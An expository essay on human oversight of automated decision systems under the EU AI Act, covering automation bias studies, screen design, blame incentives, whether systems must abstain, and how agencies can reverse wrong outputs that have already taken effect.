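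Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released, because judges in this city received cases more or less at random within each shift.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues, but they were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

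The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rate for other people fell by as much as about 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

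### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether overseers would correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some got their advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated. Both groups followed the advice equally often, in about 55% of cases.

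Oversight therefore didn't remove the discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Centre, reported that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to take the advice when it suited their own preferences, including one for candidates like themselves. An earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024) describes the professionals as largely ignoring the AI. That is compatible with the 55% figure if each choice was between two candidates, because people who ignored the advice completely would still have matched it about half the time.

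The task may also have been close to impossible. One recommendation to prefer Marco to Giulia doesn't reveal discrimination, because Marco might be the better candidate. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. An overseer who handles one file at a time never makes that comparison, so an override button on each file is the wrong way to correct this kind of error.

### Clinicians with AI advice

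Bauer cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That percentage doesn't show whether they made more errors with the AI than they would have without it.

In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other doctors.

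All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so knowing that language models make mistakes did not fully protect them. This matters for Article 14(4)(b), which asks only that overseers remain aware of automation bias. The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone or how much the training helped.

### Why some overseers did better

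The findings on the hotline workers and the bail judges are compatible because the two groups faced different tests. The workers had a tool with bad data in it, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that they could still hear the call and look up the correct records. The judges had an algorithm that worked as intended, and they had to predict what a stranger would do over the following months. A person with access to the file can often see that a number in it is wrong, but few people can predict behaviour better than a decent statistical model.

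The insurance payout in the welfare officer's case is the same kind of error as those at the hotline. The officer can find it by checking the bank statement, without being especially good at prediction. If she instead overrides a score because an applicant "seems unreliable", she is probably in the same position as the weaker judges.

The judges also had less time than the hotline workers. They usually made up their minds from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The hotline workers had time to inspect the records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Officers may lose a skill they no longer practise, so an agency may need to have them decide some files without the score.

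Feedback is poor in both settings. A judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a hotline worker may hear nothing more about a family whose case was not investigated. The welfare officer hears about a wrong rejection only if the applicant complains. None of them can easily tell which of their overrides were mistakes, and this may be why the judges' experience made so little difference.

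An agency that found out which officers override poorly might want to take the power away from them, and Angelova and colleagues raise the question of how to constrain the least skilled decision-makers. Taking it away would be hard to reconcile with Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, which gives the power to whoever oversees the system. But the agency can assign oversight to other people, since Article 26(2) requires overseers to be competent.

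### Ben Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm even when organisations follow them. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews 41 such policies. It argues that most of them wrongly assume people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that people who try often make decisions less accurate or less fair.

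The rules then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would have trouble defending an inaccurate scoring tool can say that an officer makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the people who bought and built the tool to the officer who approved its output. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment.

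The hotline study is the best factual reply to Green, because it shows trained people catching real errors at an agency. But it doesn't refute him. He proposes that agencies should have such evidence before they rely on people, and nobody knew before the fault occurred that the Allegheny workers would catch it.

Another reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, and that they can learn to do better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer must understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so, and the organisation must give her time and a clearly defined task.

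The framework also includes someone who watches for patterns across many cases, as Baum and Laux recommend, and adds compliance staff who enforce legal duties. This addresses the problem identified by the Joint Research Centre better than further training for the recruiters would. The framework comes from a seminar of specialists in several disciplines. It is mainly a way to plan oversight and does not prove that oversight planned this way reduces harm.

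Whether Green's criticism applies to the Act depends on how courts read it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat Article 14(4)(b) as requiring only a notice about automation bias. They argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot claim that if it never checks whether its measures work. If courts agree, the Act already contains part of what Green wants. Otherwise, a provider could comply by warning officers about automation bias, even though such warnings do little to reduce it.

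The stronger reading will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision can't prove automation bias, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. A court would probably rely on experts to examine the working conditions and the records, for instance to check whether an officer approved a 40-page file in nine seconds. People may also disagree about which answer is correct. A provider may define fair hiring as selecting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, but discrimination law doesn't use that threshold, and an overseer has to protect people's legal rights.

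### What the screen changes

An officer who decides before she sees the system's recommendation can't simply adopt it, so many designers favour that order. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer or making them wait for the AI's. People accepted wrong advice less often with the designs that made them think first, but they liked those designs less.

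A 2022 experiment, *Who Goes First?*, found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People seem to defend an answer once they have given it. Recording a reading first can raise f as well as c in the formula above, so it suits doubtful cases better than routine ones.

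Displaying confidence has a more modest effect. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence values helped people decide when to trust a system but did not by themselves improve the final decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That is reasonable if extreme scores are more reliable, but it leaves people most exposed to confident errors, such as a 4 caused by a misread payout.

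Explanations can persuade people to accept an AI's recommendation without helping them check it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The Allegheny tool displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

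It probably matters whether the officer can check the explanation against a source. "Low score because of high income" sounds convincing but gives her nothing to check. If the explanation is "Monthly income €2,400, from the bank statement of 3 May", with a link to the statement, she can find the insurance payout in seconds.

Adding a step to a choice makes that choice less attractive. In Allegheny, overriding required a supervisor's signature in the one situation where Fogliato and colleagues found hints of automation bias, but they could not separate the signature's effect from that of the flag itself. Adding a step to accepting, such as typing the income figure from the bank statement before approving a rejection, makes overriding relatively more attractive. If there are too many such steps, officers will start to click through them, which is also a problem when people approve the actions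 of AI agents.

Some evidence supports requiring reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But if only overrides require reasons, accepting the AI's output becomes the easier choice, as it does when only overrides require a second signature. An agency should therefore ask for reasons whether a person accepts or overrides the output.

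### What to show after the system abstains

A system that abstains has usually still produced a tentative answer. When the welfare system defers an application with a score of 31, its tentative answer is "reject", and the designer has to decide whether to show that answer to the officer.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested how accurately people judged wildlife images from conservation work that an AI system had deferred to them. They varied whether people were told about the deferral and whether they saw the system's prediction. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

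This makes sense, because the system defers the cases on which its guess is least reliable, and people tend to move towards a guess they see. If they are told only that the system deferred, they learn that the case needs care. Sorting wildlife images is very different from deciding benefit claims, so an agency should repeat the test with its own officers. Until then, the screen for a deferred application should show the reason for the deferral but not the 31.

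An agency that measures its reviewers' error rate with the guess on screen may therefore get a misleadingly high figure.

### Who takes the blame

An officer who follows the system can say that she followed the system. If she overrides a rejection and the applicant turns out not to qualify, the decision has her name on it. Suppose she thinks the recommendation has a probability q of being wrong, and expects blame Bₒ for a mistaken override and Bₐ for a mistaken acceptance. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should override only when

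q > Bₒ/(Bₒ + Bₐ).

If the two kinds of blame are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If a failed override brings four times as much blame, she has to be 80% sure the system is wrong. If the blame is equal but only one wrong rejection in ten is discovered, she has to be about 91% sure. The agency, by contrast, should want her to override a rejection as soon as she thinks it more than a third likely to be wrong, given the earlier weights of 20 units for a wrong rejection and 10 for a wrong grant.

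Studies of bail judges suggest officials do respond to such pressures. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who followed one would have an excuse if the person released committed a crime.

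*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more closely without noticeably improving their decisions.

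Staff below the judges faced similar pressure, since few people will blame an official for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied in 2023, pretrial officers could recommend an override if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

The law does little to correct this imbalance. The AI Act's fines fall on organisations, so an officer who accepts a wrong rejection doesn't risk one. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm. But that directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not a household's wrongful loss of €600 in benefits. The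 household has to rely on an appeal or on national rules on the liability of public bodies.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) might design its system to make overseers doubt its outputs too much, for example by attaching warnings to sound ones. The provider would look careful, but the mistaken overrides would harm the deployer and the applicants.

An agency can change how it assigns blame to its officers. It can judge both overrides and accepted recommendations by what the officer knew at the time instead of by how the case turned out. It can also drop any target for keeping overrides low. Planting test cases with known answers would help too, because they expose wrongly accepted recommendations that the officer would otherwise never learn about.

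## Whether the law requires systems to abstain

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to reject a system's output. It does not specify whether the provider must also build a system that can abstain from giving one. A person can override a wrong output only if she notices the error, and a system that abstained on doubtful cases would help her catch some of them.

A system's ability to abstain is separate from an officer's ability to override it. The welfare agency's system recommends "grant" or "reject" for every application, and an officer can still change "reject" to "grant". Another system might abstain on every doubtful case but send all its other decisions straight to the payment system, where no officer could stop them. A duty to abstain would therefore need a basis other than the word "override", such as the requirement that oversight be effective, or the Act's rules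 on risk management, information and accuracy.

### The case against a duty

Article 14(4)(d) lists only actions that a person takes. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), points (d) and (e) recognise that overseers must be able to change the output or stop the system. Bauer likewise treats a human's ability to override as the core of Article 14. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines oversight as a person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. None of these accounts limits what the model may output.

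An override can also be very simple. *Human Oversight*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, gives the example of editing the output by hand, which works just as well on a system that never abstains.

Proportionality also qualifies the duty. Recital 73, the Act's explanation of human oversight, describes certain built-in mechanisms but adds "where appropriate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter *In Principle*, infers that legislators did not intend to force every provider of a high-risk system to include them. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, see less room for leniency because every system covered by Article 14 is high-risk. That is a reason to demand strong oversight, but it doesn't settle which technique a provider must use.

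Griesel and Matschak also trace the drafting history, including a 2020 European Commission White Paper that gave examples of oversight measures. One was a built-in limit at which the system would, for instance, hand the decision to a human. The drafters therefore knew about a form of abstention, but Article 14 doesn't list it. The omission isn't conclusive, since the White Paper also mentioned human approval of each output before it takes effect, which the Act requires only for remote biometric identification. More likely, legislators left providers to choose among the measures.

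### The case for a duty

Oversight must be effective, and Baum and Laux point out that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. An officer who opens only some of the 10,000 files needs a way to know which ones to open. Article 14(4) also requires that she be able to detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly. She can hardly interpret "reject" correctly if the label doesn't show that the system nearly recommended a grant.

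Recital 73 comes closest to describing what the overseer needs. In the Council of the EU's official text, it is "essential, as appropriate" that high-risk systems include "mechanisms to guide and inform" her so that she can decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals create no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A court assessing an agency's oversight would probably want to know how an officer was meant to know when to intervene. A confidence value beside the recommendation could be enough, because it also guides and informs.

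Three other articles support the case to different degrees:

- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Recital 72 adds that the instructions should cover the system's limitations and the uses it is not meant for. A provider can disclose all this without ever withholding an answer.
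- **Article 15** requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out. Under paragraph 4, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 gives the example of a system that safely interrupts itself when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. That is very close to abstention, but both passages say "may".
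- **Article 9** requires a continuous process for identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks, as *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces it. Under paragraph 5, the provider must eliminate or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

Article 9 is the best support for the argument that the law requires systems to abstain. A forced answer to an unfamiliar case is a foreseeable risk, and a provider that could reduce it through design can't simply mention it in the manual. However, the duty is to reduce the risk, so any design that reduces it enough meets the duty. Whether that design has to include abstention depends on the system.

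### A benefit score with a fixed cut-off

The welfare agency's system returns "reject" for both a score of 49 and a score of 2. Showing the officer the score would remove much of the problem. The review gate could also use the score, for example by holding every application that scores between 10 and 90.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared models trained to defer with a simpler design that measures uncertainty separately and defers when it passes a threshold. In tests on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, the simpler design looked promising. It seems unlikely to matter legally whether the model itself returns "no recommendation" or a separate gate holds the case because of its score.

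A warning such as "large one-off payment, check income" would work if it appeared on the file it concerned. A stated limit of use, for example that nobody has validated the system for people paid from abroad, would work if the agency set those applications aside before scoring them, but would do little if it only appeared deep in a manual.

The Act therefore probably doesn't require this system to abstain. Abstention may still be the better design, given the evidence that people judge deferred cases best without seeing the system's guess. But a provider can comply without choosing the best design, as long as its design makes oversight effective. A provider would have trouble showing this if its system displayed only the label, with no score, warning or usable limit.

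### A face search that always names somebody

Suppose a camera system compares passers-by with a watch list of 1,000 people and always returns the closest match. In one day 10,000 people walk past, ten of whom are on the list. The system returns 10,000 matches, at least 9,990 of which are wrong. Two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, so at a minute per check, verifying all 10,000 would take about 333 hours of work.

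The provider could instead set a minimum similarity. If two different people's faces pass it with probability f, the chance that a passer-by wrongly matches at least one of N people on the list is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If f is one in a million and N is 1,000, this is about 0.1%, or roughly ten wrong names a day. Verifying these and up to ten correct names would take about 40 minutes.

Displaying the similarity beside each of the 10,000 names wouldn't have the same effect, because somebody would still have to read them all. A warning on nearly every match wouldn't have that effect either. A stated limit could confine the system to places where everyone is in the database, such as a staff entrance, but that would rule out using it on a crowd.

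This system therefore needs some way to return no name. "No match" is strictly an answer, because it means that nobody on the list looks similar enough, while "image too blurred to compare" would be an abstention. The distinction probably has little legal importance. *In Principle* notes that Article 14 applies to AI systems, not models, so the provider can leave the model unchanged and add software that discards weak matches before anyone sees them.

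### An insulin device at night

One example is a device that reads its wearer's blood sugar from a sensor and gives insulin automatically, assuming it counts as high-risk. At 3 a.m., the sensor comes loose and the readings start to jump.

A sleeping user can't read a confidence value on the screen. An alarm might wake her, but perhaps only after the device has given the insulin dose. A stated limit against overnight use would exclude hours when she particularly needs help. The device has to stop calculating new doses from readings it can't trust. Giving no insulin could also harm her, so the device could perhaps return to a preset background rate while the alarm sounds.

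In a hospital, a nurse could carry out some of the oversight measures. At home, there may be no deployer in the legal sense because, as In Principle points out, the Act's duties do not apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes. The provider then has to build the protection into the device.

Articles 9 and 15 provide a better legal basis for requiring a system to abstain than Article 14 does. A loose sensor is a foreseeable fault that the provider can design for, and recital 75 describes nearly the same response. Medical-device law has its own safety rules and might require the same thing even without the AI Act.

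### Why abstention cannot replace the override

Suppose the wearer eats a snack with 6 grams of carbohydrate and enters 60 by mistake. The sensor works, and 60 grams is an ordinary meal, so there is no reason for the device to abstain. It calculates a mealtime dose ten times as large as she needs. The wearer knows what she ate, and she has to be able to cancel the dose.

The same problem arises in the other two systems. A listed man's twin brother may pass any similarity threshold that the man himself would. If welfare officers could decide only the deferred cases, nobody would have the power to correct the 240 errors among the 8,000 applications the system answered.

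Article 14(4)(d) covers "any particular situation", including those in which the system's confidence is high. Allowing overrides only when confidence is low would therefore conflict with the article, though an agency worried about bad overrides might favor this restriction because it would give officers fewer chances to overturn correct outputs.

Abstention might make confident errors harder to catch. Officers who know that the system defers doubtful cases may assume that any file with a recommendation has already been checked. A provider that adds abstention should test whether officers then miss more errors in the cases the system answers.

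### Proposals for a compulsory third state

Lev Goukassian's Ternary Moral Logic proposes giving AI systems three states: proceed (+1), refuse (−1) and, between them, a pause (0) called the "Sacred Zero". FractonicMind's *Ternary Moral Logic* presents it as a direct implementation of Articles 9 to 17 and 61 of the AI Act. The system keeps detailed logs and calculates an "Ethical Uncertainty Score". When the score is above a threshold, the system defers, pausing to ask for more information or a human review.

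A provider could design a system to abstain to help meet Article 14 of the AI Act, but the Act does not require it. *Ternary Moral Logic* (Goukassian, 2025) calls its own framework mandatory. Under that framework, a missing log creates an irrebuttable presumption of maximum fault, and executives who manipulate the thresholds are personally liable. The AI Act requires logs but contains neither rule, and it does not prescribe how many output states a system must have.

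Some of FractonicMind's references to the Act are also wrong. It cites Article 61 for post-market monitoring, which was the article's number in the Commission's 2021 proposal. In the adopted Act, monitoring falls within Articles 72 to 94, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* shows. FractonicMind also claims that Article 9 requires risk management not to unduly impair performance, but Article 9 has no such requirement.

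The descriptions of the third state also conflict. According to FractonicMind's main page, the system halts when uncertainty is high. Goukassian describes a pause that records hesitation while "never halting execution". In the welfare agency, that could mean the rejection letter goes out and the officer gets a log entry. FractonicMind's *Ternary Moral Logic & the EU AI Act* instead describes the Sacred Zero as a set of non-negotiable rules that "cannot be overridden". If even the overseer cannot override them, this conflicts with Article 14(4)(d). The built-in constraints in recital 73 bind the system, not its human operator.

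One of FractonicMind's examples is a benefits system that uses postcodes in a discriminatory way. The postcode raises the uncertainty score and triggers a human review. But every application has a postcode, so if its presence is enough to cause a pause, the agency would have to review all 10,000 cases. It would be more sensible to remove the postcode from the model first, then check for other data that produce the same bias.

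*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation and Systemic Risk* makes a more modest proposal. It argues that uncertainty estimates "should be a required component" of deployed general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and could fulfil some of the Act's transparency requirements. This is a claim about what the law should require, and a system can provide an estimate and still answer. A longer version, *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), warns that developers may avoid producing the estimates during training because the extra computation could bring a model under the stricter rules for systemic risk.

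### What a standard, guideline or ruling could change

The text supports no general duty for systems to abstain. It requires the provider to give overseers a workable way of knowing when to intervene, but does not specify the method. For some systems, including the face search and the insulin device, the only workable method may be to withhold an answer.

A court could read the law as requiring more than its literal wording. *In Principle* does this for human oversight. It finds no article that expressly tells deployers to apply oversight, but concludes that they must, partly because Article 27 requires some of them to describe how they implement it. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to abstention, because no article presupposes that a system can abstain.

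A harmonised standard could require a "no answer" output. A provider could still use another method, but it would lose the presumption of conformity for that requirement and have to show that its method works. The draft standard's table of contents does not list abstention among the intervention functions. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, delays to the standards have helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

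The Commission's promised guidelines could explain when a confidence value or warning is enough, though they wouldn't bind the courts. The Court of Justice could rule that oversight is ineffective if overseers have to find errors without any help from the system, which would make some kind of signal compulsory. Abstention itself would be compulsory only if the Court also found that no other signal was enough. That finding is most likely in a case about a system that acts before anyone can respond.

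Until then, a provider that decides against abstention should record which signal overseers receive instead and test whether they act on it.

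## Reversing an output that has already taken effect

An officer who finds an error only after an output has passed the review gate has to reverse the output, and by then other people and programs have acted on it. Some of the welfare agency's 10,000 monthly applications are renewals from households that already receive the €600 monthly benefit. Suppose that on 20 February the system mistakes an insurance payout for regular income in one renewal and recommends "reject". An officer accepts the recommendation, and the benefit stops. On 20 April a colleague finds the mistake.

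In February, the agency could have corrected the rejection by changing one field from "reject" to "grant". By April, that change would not undo its effects. The household has missed two payments. The agency's software has also recorded the household as "overpaid" from December to February and issued a demand for €1,800, of which the household has paid €150. The city's housing office has received a fraud flag and put the family's rent subsidy on hold. The landlord has charged €40 for late rent.

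### Erasable, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is erasable if the agency can restore the earlier condition and leave nobody worse off. A fraud flag in the agency's own database is erasable as long as nobody has used it. An effect is compensable if a new action can make up for it, at least roughly. If the agency misses a benefit payment due on 1 March, it can pay the money in April, but the recipient will have gone without it in the meantime.

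Other effects are irreversible. If the agency discloses a woman's new address to a violent former partner, it can't make him forget the address. A patient who was refused a treatment in the one month when it would have worked can't benefit from it later. Either of them may be owed compensation, but it won't make the woman's address secret again or the patient's treatment effective.

*The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs*, a 2026 tianpan.co blog post about AI agents, argues that reversibility is a fixed property of each action, so designers should classify each action's reversibility before the system runs. An agency can do this by listing every effect its software can trigger alongside the action that would compensate for it.

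The category also depends on how much time has passed. Suppose people and programs consult a fraud flag at random, once every five days on average. The chance that nobody has used it after t days is e^(−t/5), which is 67% after two days and 1.5% after three weeks. If the software exports all flags to the housing office at 23:00, the flag is erasable until then and at best compensable afterwards. The agency's list therefore needs a time limit for each effect as well as a category.

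### What the agency has to keep

To reverse a wrong output, the software should start from the record as it stood before the output took effect and apply every later change except those the output caused. Suppose the household reported a new address on 10 March and the benefit rose to €620 on 1 April. Restoring the February record alone would bring back the old address and the old rate. Applying the later changes keeps the new address and gives arrears of €600 + €620 = €1,220. This works only if the software stores each change as a separate entry, with its date and cause, and never overwrites the old value.

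The agency also has to keep the output, the data behind it and the version number of the model that produced it. An officer can correct this household's case without knowing the version, but the agency needs it to find other households with the same problem. If a January update introduced the income error, the agency can search that version's outputs for households with one unusually large deposit. Without version numbers, it would have to recheck every rejection made after the earliest date the error might have begun, or wait for people to complain.

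The hardest record to obtain is the list of everything that used the output. Each program that reads an output has to log that it did so and what it did next. If five programs use every output, and three more use the results of each of those five, the log gains 20 entries per output, or 200,000 a month. At one kilobyte each, these take up 200 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Changing up to 20 programs to write the entries is expensive, and some of those programs belong to other organisations. The log also misses manual uses, such as an employee pasting a list of flagged households into a spreadsheet.

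Sending out fewer copies makes this easier. If the housing office looks up the flag in the agency's database each time, a single correction reaches every later lookup, and the database can record who looked. Decisions the office made before the correction still stand, so somebody has to reopen them.

Most of the work of reversing an output happens outside the provider's product, although Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make reversal possible. The provider can at least label every output with a unique number and the model version, and have the product alert connected programs when the agency withdraws an output.

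### The saga pattern

Database designers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all happen or all fail. A long-running transaction holds on to the data it uses, which delays shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and allowing other work in between. The database guarantees that either every short transaction finishes or compensating transactions run to amend the partial result.

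If the last step of a four-step saga fails, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, also describes a "pivot", the step after which the saga has to go forward. Steps with a compensating action belong before the pivot, and steps that the software can retry until they succeed belong after it. At the agency, sending the fraud flag to another office is a natural pivot, so it should happen as late as possible.

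The agency's case differs from a standard saga because no step failed. The claim closed, the debt notice arrived and the flag reached the housing office, all as designed. Two months later, an officer found that the process should never have started. The agency therefore has to keep the saga's record and compensating actions available long after the last step has succeeded, and let an officer start those actions.

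The pattern also fails when a step has no true compensation. The computer maker Oxide gives an example from its own software, where undoing a partly completed disk deletion may come too late to make the disk usable again. The compensating action therefore marks the disk as "Faulted" instead of restoring its previous status, and someone can start the deletion again from there. The agency needs a similar status, such as "Restored, loss outstanding", for a family that has lost its home. Marking the case "active" would hide the loss, while the new status would keep the case open for a person to deal with.

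Compensating actions can also fail. The housing office's server may be down, or the household may have closed its bank account. Codemia's *Sagas*, a software tutorial, warns that this leaves the reversal half finished and recommends alerts and a tool for manual repair. If a reversal needs five compensating actions and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). An agency that reverses 60 decisions a month would have about six incomplete reversals.

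Retrying a failed action helps, but it can create a new error. If the arrears go through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry pays the household twice, for a total of €2,440. Each compensating action therefore has to be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The agency can do this by giving the payment a unique number and having the payment system ignore any repeat of that number.

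Outsiders can also see a saga's intermediate results. The landlord knows that the rent was late, and compensation won't change that. The agency also can't safely undo everything that others did in response. Suppose a charity office run by the city gave the family €300 in emergency aid because the family had no income. If undoing the rejection automatically undid every decision based on it, the city would demand the €300 back. Database researchers call this chain reaction a cascading abort, and *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) presents compensation as a way to avoid it. The agency can pay the arrears and let a person decide whether the family keeps the emergency aid.

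### Restoring a benefit stopped by mistake

For this household, it would be better to prevent further harm first and then make each correction after the ones it depends on than to undo the original steps in strict reverse order. The original process began by closing the claim and ended with a letter, so strict reversal would give the family an apology before any money. The agency would also try to pay the arrears before reopening the claim, and payment software that checks for an active claim would reject the payment.

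| Step | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent further harm | Pause debt collection and automatic letters as soon as the officer starts the reversal | Phoning an outside debt collector |
| Restore the entitlement | Reopen the claim from 1 March and link the new decision to the old one | Deciding that the household qualified |
| Pay the arrears | Calculate and send €1,220 | Dealing with a closed account or the emergency aid |
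| Cancel the debt notice | Cancel the €1,800 demand and refund the €150 | Withdrawing any court action |
| Correct the copied fraud flag | Send a correction to the housing office and repeat it until the office confirms | Reopening the decision on the rent subsidy, which only the housing office can do |
| Tell the claimant | Draft a letter that lists each correction | Explaining the error and asking about other losses |

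Software can handle most of the reversal within the agency's own records, but people must handle any step that needs judgement or involves another organisation. The question about other losses is easy to leave out, but it is needed because the landlord's €40 fee won't appear in any log. If the agency covers the fee, the household receives €1,220 + €150 + €40 = €1,410.

One named person should stay responsible for the case until every recipient has confirmed its correction. Otherwise the benefits team may close the file once it has paid the arrears, while the rent subsidy is still on hold.

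### Thousands of reversals at once

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, had to undo thousands of benefit suspensions, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a press release from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. HMRC had used database matching rather than AI, but reversing the suspensions posed the same problems as reversing an AI output.

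HMRC compared its child benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,000 of them (59%) were eligible. (The release also gives a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning, with no explanation of the difference.) Some of the travel data came from airline bookings that nobody had used, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

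An earlier pilot included a check against payroll tax records, but HMRC dropped it for the larger rollout. HMRC confirmed 38% of investigated matches as ineligible in the rollout, down from 54% in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

HMRC brought the payroll check back, reinstated some payments automatically and let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone. It told the National Audit Office that around 40% of the eligible claimants had got their payments back automatically by mid-November. But it couldn't say how long reinstatement took on average, because its performance data focused on compliance. An agency that wants to know whether its reversals work should record the time from the wrong decision to each correction, as well as the number of cases closed.

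By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each, to 51 people, fewer than one in 250 of the eligible claimants. HMRC described the level of complaints and compensation as low. Few families may have had other losses, or few may have known they could claim for them. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends a payment, which should reveal many errors before they need reversing.

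### The two-week limit in the Platform Work Directive

The AI Act sets no deadline for reversing an output, but the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, sets one for outputs that affect people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo.

Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects these staff from dismissal and discipline for this work. Article 26 of the AI Act gives overseers no such protection, although fear of blame can discourage them from overriding. Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

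Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a review. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify the decision without delay and within two weeks of adopting it. If it can't, it must offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or ceasing to use it.

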